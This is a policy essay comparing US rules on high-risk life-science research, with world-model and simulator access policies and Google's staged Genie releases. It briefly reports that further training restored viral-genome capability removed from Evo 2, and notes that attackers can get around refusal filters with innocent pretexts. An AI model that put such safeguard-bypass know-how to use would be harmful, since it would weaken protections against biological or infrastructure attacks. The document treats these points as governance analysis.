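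The order allowed 120 days for a replacement policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months. That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026 and now governs federal funding.

| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who screens first | The researcher, then a committee at the institution | The same, with a written declaration that a named official certifies |
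| What triggers review | A listed agent and one of nine outcomes, or a pandemic pathogen and one of four | Any biological agent that could produce one of seven outcomes with serious consequences for society |
| Who advises or decides | The funding agency, with a departmental panel for pandemic pathogens | A single government-wide board advises and the funding agency decides |
| Possible results | Fund, fund with a plan, or refuse | No funding if the work meets the definition of dangerous; otherwise as before |
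| Work done only on a computer | Voluntary review | Not prohibited, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern" |

The largest change is the removal of the agent list. A list is quick to check, but it misses anything new. The 2026 ban extends to "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody has made one, so they would not have fit well on a list of known pathogens.

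Dropping the list also extends oversight to work that few people fear. The 2024 list deliberately left out the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The Chinese magazine 科技导报 reports that about half of the 40 projects officials suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, although the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects will stay suspended for now, according to the magazine.

Officials and scientists disagree about whether the new policy is clearly worded. In its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) promises "a single, clear standard" in place of several subjective ones. But even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of those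 scientists, Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told 科技导报 that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said its purpose was to chill all research on infectious disease.

The text supports the worry about vagueness. The government will not fund research with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes, but will consider research that "could potentially" have one, once the board has reviewed it. The policy defines the lower threshold in almost the same words as in 2024, but it does not define "substantial", the word that separates a banned experiment from one subject to review. In a footnote, the government also asks reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so two careful committees could disagree about whether the same experiment is banned.

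Enforcement is much stricter. A researcher who finds that a project may have crossed into the banned category must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. A laboratory can lose its grants, and its eligibility for new ones for up to five years, over a false declaration or a failure to recognise and report such work.

The board may also audit up to 25% of the declarations in which researchers say their work raises no concern. If it audits at that maximum rate and picks at random, the chance that it examines at least one of $k$ false declarations is

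$$1 - 0.75^{k}$$

Most oversight schemes focus on researchers who declare a problem. Auditing the others gives researchers a reason to answer carefully and shows the board how often honest people misread the definitions. If the board audits a random quarter of the declarations that report no problem, it has a 25% chance of checking a single false declaration and a 76% chance of checking at least one of five.

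The new review system is still being set up. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for creating the board, 17 November for agencies' guidance, and 16 January 2027 for institutions to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it was working to implement the policy. In a separate *Request for Comment* (2026), which closed on 19 October, NIH proposed extending its biosafety rules to all biological hazards while easing them for low-risk work.

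### Research done only on a computer

In 2024 the U.S. government encouraged institutions to review computational models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen or toxin, including whether to build them at all and how to share their results and data. The 2026 policy does not repeat this voluntary measure. Its ban does not cover using software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The policy's ban and review apply once a proposal includes plans to make what the software designed. The White House science office will also convene a group of officials to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

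A reasonable argument for this division is that a design can't infect anyone until someone turns it into an organism, which takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Authorities can put controls at those later stages. According to Nextgov, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in June in asking Congress to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and keep records of them. If that screening is weak, the exemption for software becomes harder to defend, because preventing misuse then depends more on controls at the design stage.

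Neither policy would have covered the milk-supply paper. Wein and Liu handled no toxin and altered no organism, and their model could not help anyone design either. It predicted the consequences of an attack, and the life-science rules have no category for that kind of help. Although this is the paper most like a physical simulator, it would get no security review today unless a journal chose to hold one.

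### AI tools for biological design

Developers of AI tools for biology have adopted their own controls. These tools include models that predict how proteins fold, propose new proteins or generate DNA sequences. Most are far more specialised than chatbots, and many come from university laboratories that routinely publish everything.

One control is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. When the Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a DNA model released with open weights in 2025, it excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. As intended, the model performed poorly on those viruses. Later that year, Black, Hanke and colleagues tested this protection in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They trained the model further on genomes of viruses that infect people and recovered part of the missing ability. Excluding data therefore raises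 the skill and effort an attacker needs, but it cannot guarantee protection once the weights are public and the missing data are easy to get.

In a February 2026 article in *Science*, researchers also proposed five levels of control on the data themselves. Most biological data would stay open, and only a small set, linking pathogens' genes to dangerous traits, would need tight control. This would work best for data that nobody has collected yet, because viral genomes that have been in public databases for decades can't be recalled.

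Tiered access is the other main approach. In 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale released the weights of the smallest version of its protein model ESM3, after filtering out sequences from viruses and from listed toxins. Academic users could run and modify this version, but the company offered the larger ones only through an online service, where it could see who was using them and withdraw access. This arrangement limits misuse only as far as the restricted versions are more capable than openly available models, and that gap narrows whenever another laboratory releases a strong open model.

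RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* in 2025 to help reviewers with limited time decide which tools to look at first. They found 1,107 tools, assessed 57 of the most advanced and put 13 (23%) in the group of highest concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open. The research group Epoch AI had earlier looked at 375 biological models and found safeguards of any kind in only 3%.

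These figures are better evidence of how open the tools are than of how dangerous they are, because the rankings rest on experts' judgement of what a tool could contribute to misuse. Nobody has run a trial that could confirm the rankings (the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested chatbots). A tool in the top group may add little if the hard part is growing the virus. Still, the index compared many tools on one scale, so a reviewer can see that most of them deserve no special attention. No one seems to have done this for physical simulators.

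### Conference checklists

Machine-learning researchers are usually asked about misuse at the end of a project. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist with each submission. In one item, they state whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the web. Authors can answer yes, no or, if the paper "poses no such risks", not applicable.

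Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave that last answer in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, a paper about making world models more useful for planning. A planner that searches through a model's predictions often picks the sequence whose end state looks closest to the goal. But that state can look close in the model's internal summary even when no short sequence of actions connects it to the goal. The team trained a model to estimate whether one state could be reached from another within a set number of steps. On a simulated navigation task, this raised the success rate from 52.8% to 83.6%.

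In the checklist, Li and colleagues say that safeguards do not apply because they are releasing a training method tested on established benchmarks, not a high-risk model or dataset. Under the separate item on harm to society, they mention the danger that someone might put a learned planner into a real robot without proper checks. That warning is about accidents and leaves open whether a better planner would help someone who meant harm.

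Their answer is defensible because the experiments involve small simulated tasks and the method contains nothing about any real place. The conference's guidance asks authors to discuss a harmful use only if the work leads directly to it. For example, a paper on a generic method for training neural networks need not mention that the method could speed up the making of deepfakes. *DualWorldBench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a similar case. It is a public test of whether AI agents can plan pickups and deliveries around simulated buildings and a campus. A warning that an agent could deliver something harmful would give a reviewer nothing to act on, and if every planning paper carried one, readers would start skipping the few that matter.

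A safeguard on Li and colleagues' paper could hardly have helped, because the idea is in the text and a competent programmer could reimplement it. Still, the paper improved the step that turns predictions into plans, which is what makes a simulator useful to someone choosing among actions. Many small general improvements can add up to a capability that no single paper would be responsible for. That accumulated effect is best assessed in a finished tool that combines such methods with real data.

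The form is more at fault than the answer. The GS-Agent team did name possible misuses of its system, in one sentence of an appendix, but nobody has to act on such a statement. The examples in the safeguards item would not lead a team with a validated building-collapse model to think the item applied to them, and they could write "not applicable" as easily as Li and colleagues did. No committee checks a random quarter of the negative answers. The checklist also comes late, since many authors post a paper publicly at about the time they submit it. One paper cannot show how most authors in the field respond, but it does show how little they have to do to answer the question.

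### What carries over to physical simulators

The order of the life-science steps would suit simulators well. The person who knows the work screens it first, people without a stake in it check the answer, and someone else decides. The 2024 criteria also cover whether a safer method would serve the same purpose, a question simulator developers seldom have to answer. A team testing a new flood code can often use an invented valley, and one demonstrating an evacuation planner can use a building that no longer exists.

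The life sciences' practice of continuous review also applies to simulators. Suppose a university group builds a model of how fire weakens generic office floors, and a reviewer finds little to worry about. A year later, a transport authority supplies drawings of one of its stations, and the group adds them to the model. Under a rule like the biologists', the group would send the new version back for review before sharing it with anyone, because the facts behind the first decision had changed. In most software projects, the developer decides once, at the first release, and then keeps adding features without another review.

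The list of regulated agents is the hardest part of life-science review to copy for physical simulators. Pathogens have names, and governments have kept lists of the ones they regulate for decades. There is no agreed list of dangerous physical scenarios, and it is not clear what an entry would look like. "Dam failure" would cover a school exercise, a statutory safety study and an attack rehearsal. A more specific entry could separate them, but only by describing the attack that officials fear, so publishing a list of such entries would help attackers. A list of pathogens reveals much less, since the diseases on it are already well known.

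The 2026 approach of listing outcomes looks more promising at first. A reviewer could ask whether a simulator:

- ranks real sites by the damage that a failure would cause;
- forecasts the consequences of deliberate damage at a named site;
- searches for the combination of failures that does the most harm;
- reconstructs the inside of a closed building;
- trains a machine to operate in a particular real place.

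But these descriptions also fit ordinary safety engineering. Dam owners forecast the consequences of failure because regulators require it, and grid operators look for the worst combination of failures to prevent it. Few biologists need to make a pathogen more transmissible, so a review trigger based on that outcome applies to few projects. The equivalent trigger for simulators would apply to thousands, and even a three-month review would delay work that keeps people safe.

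The difference comes partly from the risk of accidents. A modified virus can escape from a careful laboratory, so the experiment is dangerous even if nobody involved means harm. Running a simulation of a collapsing bridge hurts nobody, and the risk of misuse arises when someone obtains the tool, the site data or the results. For simulators, then, the listed outcomes make more sense as reasons to review a release, a new group of users or a new dataset than as reasons to review the calculation itself.

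Extending biology's exemption for computer work to physical simulators would be a serious mistake. Biologists can largely exempt software because dangerous biological work also has a physical stage, in which people buy materials and grow organisms. A physical simulator is entirely computational, so the exemption would cover all of it. Depending on the event, someone using a forecast in an attack may need explosives, which governments control, or only a vehicle, which they don't. Reviewers therefore have to identify a later control rather than assume that one exists.

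Biology reviewers get their authority from research funding, since a university that loses federal grants for five years may lose its laboratories. Simulator reviewers will often lack that authority, because companies selling world models to film studios and volunteers maintaining free simulation code have no such grants to lose. These developers would be reviewed only if a law, a customer's contract or a data owner's conditions required it, or if they chose to be. The data owner is often in the strongest position to insist on a review. A transport authority, for example, can refuse to hand over its drawings until somebody has reviewed the project.

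## Arguments for and against restricting access

A data owner who can insist on a review still has to decide what to do with the result. Many of the arguments about that decision come from older disputes over language models and software flaws. Some do not suit simulators of physical events, because a dam takes longer to repair than a program.

### Releases that nobody can take back

A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defining feature of open weights and calls for developers to set stricter limits before such a release. Some of the team work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models and so has a commercial reason to play the problem down.

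According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from its hosting site is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can find copies elsewhere. The developer also can't make people install corrections. A planning office might keep using a flood model that predicts flooding on the wrong street, years after the developer fixed the error.

The usual reply is that waiting helps only if it keeps the capability scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the lead at 6 to 12 months. Both figures are for AI models in general, and there seems to be no equivalent for world models. If the lead is similar, one developer's restraint delays wider access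 by a few months, which is enough time for a utility to change a procedure but not to rebuild a substation. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example if a town floods before anyone there has seen a forecast.

A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible, without refusing to publish them. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights last.

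### Rehearsal without errors or witnesses

Someone planning an attack normally has to visit places, test equipment and make mistakes, any of which can attract attention. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) warns that with world models "harmful paths may be rehearsed, optimized, and selected before physical deployment". The warning concerns AI agents but applies equally to people. Zhang and colleagues describe such rehearsal as an advantage for soldiers, who could practise remotely with allies and limit their "exposure to adversary surveillance". Terrorists could use simulators in the same way to avoid police attention.

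Suppose a plot requires ten visits to a site and guards have a 5% chance of noticing each one. The probability that all ten go unnoticed is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If a simulator replaces eight of the visits, the probability rises to $0.95^{2}$, or about 90%. The simulator has cut the chance of discovery from about 40% to about 10% without making the plotters more skilled.

This argument assumes that plots are usually caught because of errors and exposure during preparation, but nobody appears to have tested this. Informants and intercepted messages also expose plots, and a simulator does not reduce those risks. A simulator also helps plotters only if it models the site accurately.

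Rehearsing on a company's website also leaves traces. The company can record that one customer has walked through the same simulated railway station eight times, but it has no such record of someone who runs downloaded weights at home. The argument about exposure is therefore a better reason to withhold weights than to close a monitored service.

### Models that improve after release

A developer might publish a world model after correctly finding that it can't predict a building collapse, and other people can then improve it. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) announced open models that Nvidia released in November. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that there are four models, each with 16 billion parameters, and that robotics teams can train them further on data from their own cameras and sensors. One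 of the models generates only the camera images and leaves contact and depth to a conventional physics engine, so its physics will improve whenever somebody connects it to a better engine.

Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do with further training. They also recommend retesting whenever the training data, design or attached tools change materially.

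Bariach makes a related point about timing, known as the Collingridge dilemma. By the time people can see what a technology does to society, it is often too well established to change. Restrictions are easier to impose early, but that is when officials know least about the technology's effects.

Further training, however, needs recordings of what the model is meant to simulate. A laboratory can't film two hours of office towers collapsing under known loads, as it can with a robot arm. Open models will therefore probably improve quickly at driving and handling objects, but slowly at structural failure. Without limits, the argument that models will improve could also be made about any tool. A reviewer can test it by asking for the errors of successive versions on the same measured event. Bariach, despite raising the dilemma, thinks an overly precautionary approach "risks its own moral failure"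 and compares world models with the printing press, which spread propaganda along with knowledge.

### Ten developers and one release

Several developers may be deciding at about the same time whether to restrict access to similar simulators, and any one of them can settle the matter for the rest by releasing its own. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, assuming that every member of a group wants the common good and judges independently whether an action would serve it. If the action is harmful, one overly optimistic member is enough to make it happen.

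Let $p$ be the chance that a developer mistakes a harmful release for a beneficial one. Each developer holds back with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ hold back with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one releases is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If ten developers, none of them reckless or greedy, each independently have a 10% chance of misjudging, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. It is about 40% if each has a 5% chance, and about 89% if each has a 20% chance.

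Ten is a realistic number, since Zhang and colleagues name seven organisations that lead work on world models and leave out smaller projects such as EchoWM, an open Chinese model that 机器之心 covered in September (*国产世界模型EchoWM开源！会发声的「可探索世界」来了*, 2026).

The formula assumes that developers make errors independently, but they read the same papers, hire from the same universities and watch one another's releases. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 10%. If they formed three independent groups whose members always made the same mistakes, it would be 27%. The true figure probably lies between 10% and 65%.

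Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could share their reasoning, discount their own optimism or defer to a law or a vote. Voting works very well in theory. If ten independent developers each have a 10% chance of misjudging, six or more will be wrong only about once in 7,000 votes. But all the developers would have to take part and accept the result, and a company that expects to lose the vote has little reason to join.

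The same mathematics is also an argument against excessive caution. If a regional flood simulator needs data from ten owners of dams, drains and bridges, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing without good reason, there is a 65% chance that at least one refuses, leaving a gap in the simulator. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of blocking as the same problem in reverse.

They also raise the objection that much historical progress came from people who defied their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, disagrees and observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

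The formula gives the chance that someone will release a simulator whose release would be harmful, so it isn't evidence that any particular simulator is dangerous. If a release would do good, having many developers is an advantage, because one cautious company can't keep the simulator from everyone.

### Rehearsal that protects people

The simulations that worry security officials also help people prepare for accidents and disasters. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3 into a simulator called the Waymo World Model, which generates what a driverless car's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers) would record. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a fire, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Simulating a tornado is useful because a car might drive for decades without meeting one, and testing a car in a real tornado would be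 too dangerous.

Waymo's engineers can change the simulated car's driving, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. They can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and check whether it could safely have gone ahead. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected.

Zhang and colleagues describe an incident commander who, as a wildfire approaches a suburb, needs to know which roads are still open, which hospitals ambulances can reach and where the power grid may fail next. Existing tools forecast these things separately. A world model might combine the forecasts and let the commander test an evacuation order in simulation before giving it, but none can do this yet.

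Supporters of restriction can reply that Waymo describes use by its own engineers, which shows that simulating rare dangers is valuable but not that the simulator needs to be published. A government could likewise give emergency planners access without giving it to everyone. This works well for a large agency that the simulator's owner already knows, but less well for a small town or volunteer rescue group that the owner hasn't considered approving.

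The protective benefits also depend on accuracy. Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely its simulated tornado matches a real one, and there are few recordings to compare it with.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Critics of secrecy argue that it hides flaws from the people who could fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, trace much of this argument to computer security. They cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers fix the ones they learn about. By contrast, armies don't publish maps of their minefields, because outsiders have little to teach them.

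Shevlane and Dafoe describe what determines whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. It helps attackers if they would not have obtained the knowledge anyway and are able to apply it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Publication helps defenders under the same two conditions, but only if people also work on a solution, an effective one exists, and it can be put in place everywhere without too great a burden.

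Applied to infrastructure, these conditions separate mistakes in a simulator from weaknesses in the structure it describes.

| Condition | Mistake in a flood code | Weak point in a real dam |
|---|---|---|
| Can attackers use the knowledge? | Rarely | Yes, if they have the means to act on it |
| Will outsiders help to solve the problem? | Yes, any river engineer can suggest a correction | They can press for repairs, but only the owner can carry them out |
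| Is there an effective solution? | Usually | Usually, though it may mean rebuilding |
| How does the solution spread? | Users download a new version | Crews work on one dam at a time, often for years |

The case for openness is therefore much stronger for the code than for a list of weak points. Shevlane and Dafoe give a similar example from 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Shevlane and Dafoe also mention drone attacks on oil facilities. There was no cheap and effective defence against these when they wrote, because a drone can approach many points from many directions.

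A simple rule shows why repair time matters so much. Suppose that a secret weakness has a yearly chance $\lambda_0$ of being the object of an attack and stays unrepaired for $T_0$ years. After publication, the figures become $\lambda_1$ and $T_1$. When the chances are small, publication lowers the total risk if

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} < \frac{T_0}{T_1}$$

Publication lowers the total risk only if it speeds up the repair by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. If publication makes an attack four times as likely each year, a software company that repairs a flaw in three weeks instead of a year still lowers its total risk, because its exposure is about 17 times shorter. A utility that replaces its equipment in five years instead of ten halves its exposure, so its total risk doubles.

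Owners and residents can sometimes protect people long before anyone finishes the repair. A town below a dam can install sirens and mark escape routes within months. These measures reduce the harm from an attack or an accidental failure, though they don't make an attack less likely. That is a good reason to publish flood maps, as the Army Corps of Engineers did, but not a list of the most important substations, because residents can do little with it.

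Partial disclosure is another possibility. *False Prophets* describes ways world models can mislead the AI agents that rely on them, but it includes no complete attack on such a system. An attacker would still have to find a suitable failure and build an attack around it. To its authors' knowledge, no publicly available agent system relied on a world model yet, so designers could use the findings before such systems were released.

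Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They deliberately leave out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth. A simulator could therefore be worth publishing even if doing so reduced security.

### Tools that attackers can already get

Opponents of restriction often point to substitutes, and new ones keep appearing. *全球首款 ！中国团队把游戏世界模型塞进一张5090，还开源了* (一水, 2026) reports that in October the Chinese company Skywork AI released Matrix-Game 4.0, an open world model that runs in real time on a single consumer graphics card. It produces 60 frames a second and responds to a key press in under 0.15 seconds. A conventional game engine tracks positions, injuries and rules, and the video model draws the picture. Matrix-Game can therefore replace another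 game generator, but not a validated model of a burning building.

In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest versions of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse. Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. They showed that capable people could copy the model, but many potential attackers are less capable, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers.

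They also reject the excuses that somebody else will soon publish the same thing or that a paper adds little to what is already in print. They want each researcher to ask which decision he or she would like the whole field to adopt. This is a useful answer to the many-developers problem, but it conflicts with the usual way of estimating added risk. A reviewer can largely reconcile the two by counting tools that people can download today and ignoring those that a rival might release next year, because nobody can control the existing tools but a rival's future release may depend partly on what everyone else decides.

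### Control by a few firms

Restrictions also give power to whoever controls access. Zhang and colleagues expect a few firms to dominate world models, because companies that already operate many robots or vehicles collect data that competitors can't get, and each new machine adds to their lead. Governments without domestic suppliers may depend on foreign simulators they can neither inspect nor replace. Tse and colleagues count a wider distribution of power among the main benefits of open weights, along with the ability to keep sensitive data on local computers. If only a few licensed companies could run accurate simulators, they could also become the main judges of whether their own products were safe.

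Open weights only partly solve the problem of concentration. A start-up that downloads Nvidia's models still lacks Waymo's driving records and may not have the computers to train on them. Restriction doesn't have to favour large firms, since a public agency could decide who gets access and on what terms. Concentration is a strong objection to licensing general simulation software but a weak one to withholding the drawings of one dam, because everybody would still be free to build simulators and compete.

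### Stanford HAI's position

Zhang and colleagues combine several of these arguments in a policy brief published in July 2026. They favour wide access and call rigid rules at this stage "premature and ill-conceived", because the technology is young and changing quickly. They group their proposals under three headings.

Zhang and colleagues want public money to pay for infrastructure the market may not supply, such as shared recordings of robots at work and simulation environments for purposes like disaster response. The National Science Foundation would coordinate these resources through the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. Other agencies would add test sites for their own sectors. Zhang and colleagues also want public funding and government purchasing to support the open weights, training methods and evaluation tools that companies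 and universities already share.

Under proportional safeguards, the rules become stricter as a system gets closer to safety-critical simulation or action in the real world. A film studio and an ambulance service could use the same model under very different rules. Zhang and colleagues prefer this to limits on each class of model, which they consider "easily gamed or outgrown". They propose four early measures:

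- The National Institute of Standards and Technology develops ways to measure whether a world model is good enough for a given use, and existing requirements for field tests stay in force until it has done so.
- Independent evaluators run the tests and set the conditions.
- Developers delete unnecessary sensor data once they have validated a simulator, and keep raw data only for validation.
- Machines keep time-stamped records of what they perceived, inferred and did, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

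In the public sector capacity approach, governments use their buying power to require independent tests of a vendor's simulator and the right to examine it. They should pay for this work as research instead of expecting suppliers to provide it on demand.

These safeguards suit organisations that buy a system openly and answer for the results. They do much less to stop someone who downloads a model to plan an attack, since that person won't hire an evaluator or keep records for investigators. Zhang and colleagues treat dual use as a serious national security problem, but their four measures don't include a way to decide whom to refuse. Rules based on the setting could still help if "setting" included the data used with the model. Stricter rules would then apply to a general model combined with the drawings of a particular station than to the model alone.

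The brief discloses that Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google. Li, one of its authors, is chief executive of World Labs and on partial leave from Stanford. All three companies develop world models and could gain from light early regulation and public spending on the field. HAI states that no outside entity sets its research agenda and that the authors had full control of the brief. Some of the brief's proposals, especially independent testing and public alternatives to private data, would also be unwelcome to a dominant company.

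The existing benchmarks also support the brief's claim that strict rules are premature, because they contain little that a detailed rule could refer to. But the lack of tests is also a reason to be careful about irreversible releases. Zhang and colleagues themselves want governments to act before the technology's direction becomes fixed, which is close to Bariach's concern about acting too late.

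### Factual questions behind the disagreement

People who agree on every fact could still disagree about how much benefit to give up for a small reduction in risk. But many of the arguments above depend on facts that somebody could find out.

- Does exposure during preparation stop attacks? Researchers could go through closed criminal cases and record how the police first learned of each plot. If visits and rehearsals seldom gave plotters away, removing them matters less.
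- How many would-be attackers could use an accurate simulator but not build or replace one? If nearly everyone falls above or below that range, restriction prevents little.
- How quickly are open models improving at predicting dangerous events? Repeated tests against the same measured floods, fires and demolitions would show this.
- How long does withholding keep a capability scarce? Evaluators could measure the time between a restricted model and the first open one that matches it on a physical test.
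- Does publication make people safer sooner? Researchers could compare dams whose flood maps the Corps has published with dams whose maps are still restricted. They could measure how much evacuation plans and repairs improved in each group after the Corps changed its policy, allowing for differences in size and ownership.
- Do legitimate users get what they need under a restriction? An owner can count the applications it refuses, but finding the towns that never applied would take a survey.

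## Choosing and running an access scheme

An access scheme should specify separately who may use the tool, the site data and the results. Most schemes are built from five options, listed here from loosest to tightest.

| Option | What it stops | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Nothing after release | The developer can't withdraw or correct copies | Users remove limits and add their own site data |
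| Hosted service with refusals and logging | Careless or openly malicious use | Customers must send their data to the operator | An attacker gives an innocent reason or switches to an open model |
| Verified users | Anonymous use, and the return of people already banned | Delay, and small groups that never apply | Stolen or lent accounts, and attackers with clean records |
| Public version with site data removed | Detailed predictions for one site | Residents and outside engineers get cruder answers | Someone finds the missing data or works it out from the results |
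| Secure facility | Copying of the tool and data | Travel, staff and slow work | Insiders remember or leak what they saw |

The order is only approximate, because an owner can combine the options. For example, a city could remove its site data from a flood simulator and let anyone download the rest. The software would then be as open as in the first option, while the data would be as closed as in the last.

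Refusing requests works better against some harms than others. A filter can often recognise a request for a fake video of a named politician, but a request to simulate flooding in an underground station looks the same whether it comes from a transport planner or an attacker. Refusing all such requests turns away planners, while accepting them means relying on someone to review the logs for misuse. The operator also stores every floor plan that customers upload, so a single theft could expose them all.

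The US Census Bureau's research data centres show how a secure facility can work. Approved researchers swear to protect confidentiality, analyse the records on the centre's own computers, and take results away only after staff have checked that the results don't identify anyone. Simulation results would be harder to check. Staff can easily spot a table with very small groups, but the most sensitive result of a grid simulation may be one sentence that an engineer can remember, as was the case with the federal grid study reported in 2014.

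The sensible choice is to apply the least restrictive option that blocks the misuse the reviewer is worried about, and only to the item that makes that misuse possible.

### How Google released Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google released both of its latest world models in stages, first to people it chose and then more widely. Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025 as a preview for "a small cohort of academics and creators". They said the model's open-ended, real-time nature raised new safety challenges, though they didn't name any specific harm, and that early access would help the team understand the risks.

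On 29 January 2026, Rivas, Breece and Chambers announced in *Project Genie* (2026) that US subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan aged 18 or older could use Genie 3. The plan cost $250 a month, according to Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026). A price like that keeps out casual pranksters, and paying it leaves a record, but an organised group could easily afford it.

Google widened access to Genie 4 much faster. When it previewed the model on 27 October 2026, only a limited number of early adopters could try it (Deutscher, 2026, *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*). On 18 November, Google announced that eligible Ultra subscribers were getting access (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It opened the model to developers a day later (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*).

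Invited users had Genie 3 for 177 days before subscribers got it, and Genie 4 for 22. Google may have needed less time with Genie 4 because it had learned from ten months of subscribers using Genie 3. But Genie 4 also does new things. Google DeepMind staff quoted by Deutscher call its simulation of people "the most dramatic leap", and three weeks is a short time to find out how subscribers will misuse it.

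Opening the API also made it harder for Google to know who the users are. Subscribers have Google accounts, but with an API, another company's program may use one developer account to send requests for thousands of people whom Google never deals with. Any identity checks on those people are then up to the developer.

The safeguards Google describes mostly address harmful content and deception:

- Google's *ai responsibility update 2026* (2026) lists child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information among the main areas its product policies cover.
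- Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes filters on the output and an invisible watermark, SynthID, intended to protect "information integrity" and prevent unwanted outputs. Google also restricted the model's ability to change what people in a video say. Genie 4 builds on the Gemini Omni family.
- Everything Genie 4 generates carries the same watermark, according to Gangwar.

"Dangerous content" could include a request for help with an attack, but none of these descriptions mentions using a generated place for reconnaissance or rehearsal. The section of *Project Genie* on building responsibly lists imperfect realism, sluggish characters and a 60-second limit. These are faults in the product, though they also make it less useful to an attacker.

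This emphasis is reasonable while Genie invents most of what it shows. Starling Lab, a research group at Stanford and the University of Southern California, gave Genie 3 a Depression-era photograph by Dorothea Lange and walked around inside the result. Genie made up everything beyond the photograph's edges, yet a casual viewer could have taken it for a real place. Starling Lab objected that the output carried no provenance metadata, the attached record journalists can use to check where a file came from. A hidden watermark helps only people who can detect it.

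The invented rooms would mislead someone planning to enter a building but would not matter to someone faking a disaster video. If a later version could accurately reproduce real interiors from a few photographs, Google would need a different safeguard, such as checking uploads for pictures of restricted sites.

Filters also have limits. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, guidance for companies that build on Gemini, warns that "motivated attackers may still succeed" in bypassing the default protections. The filters that customers cannot switch off cover child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text.

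### Open models that run at home

A user whom Google refuses can use an open model instead. Robbyant, a Chinese robotics company, published the code and weights of LingBot-World in January 2026. *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026) says the release is meant to narrow the gap between open and closed technology. At first, most people could not run the model because it needed "enterprise-grade GPUs", according to Robbyant's *lingbot worldModel* page.

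That barrier did not last long. In April, *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) described a model with 5 billion parameters that produced high-definition video at 40 frames a second. In July, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) described the second LingBot-World in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*. The system's main version has 14 billion parameters, and a small one with 1.3 billion runs on a single graphics card. They ran the system for over an hour and saw no decline in picture quality, while in their own comparison Genie 3 lasts only minutes. Users can also change the scene by typing, as they can in Genie 4.

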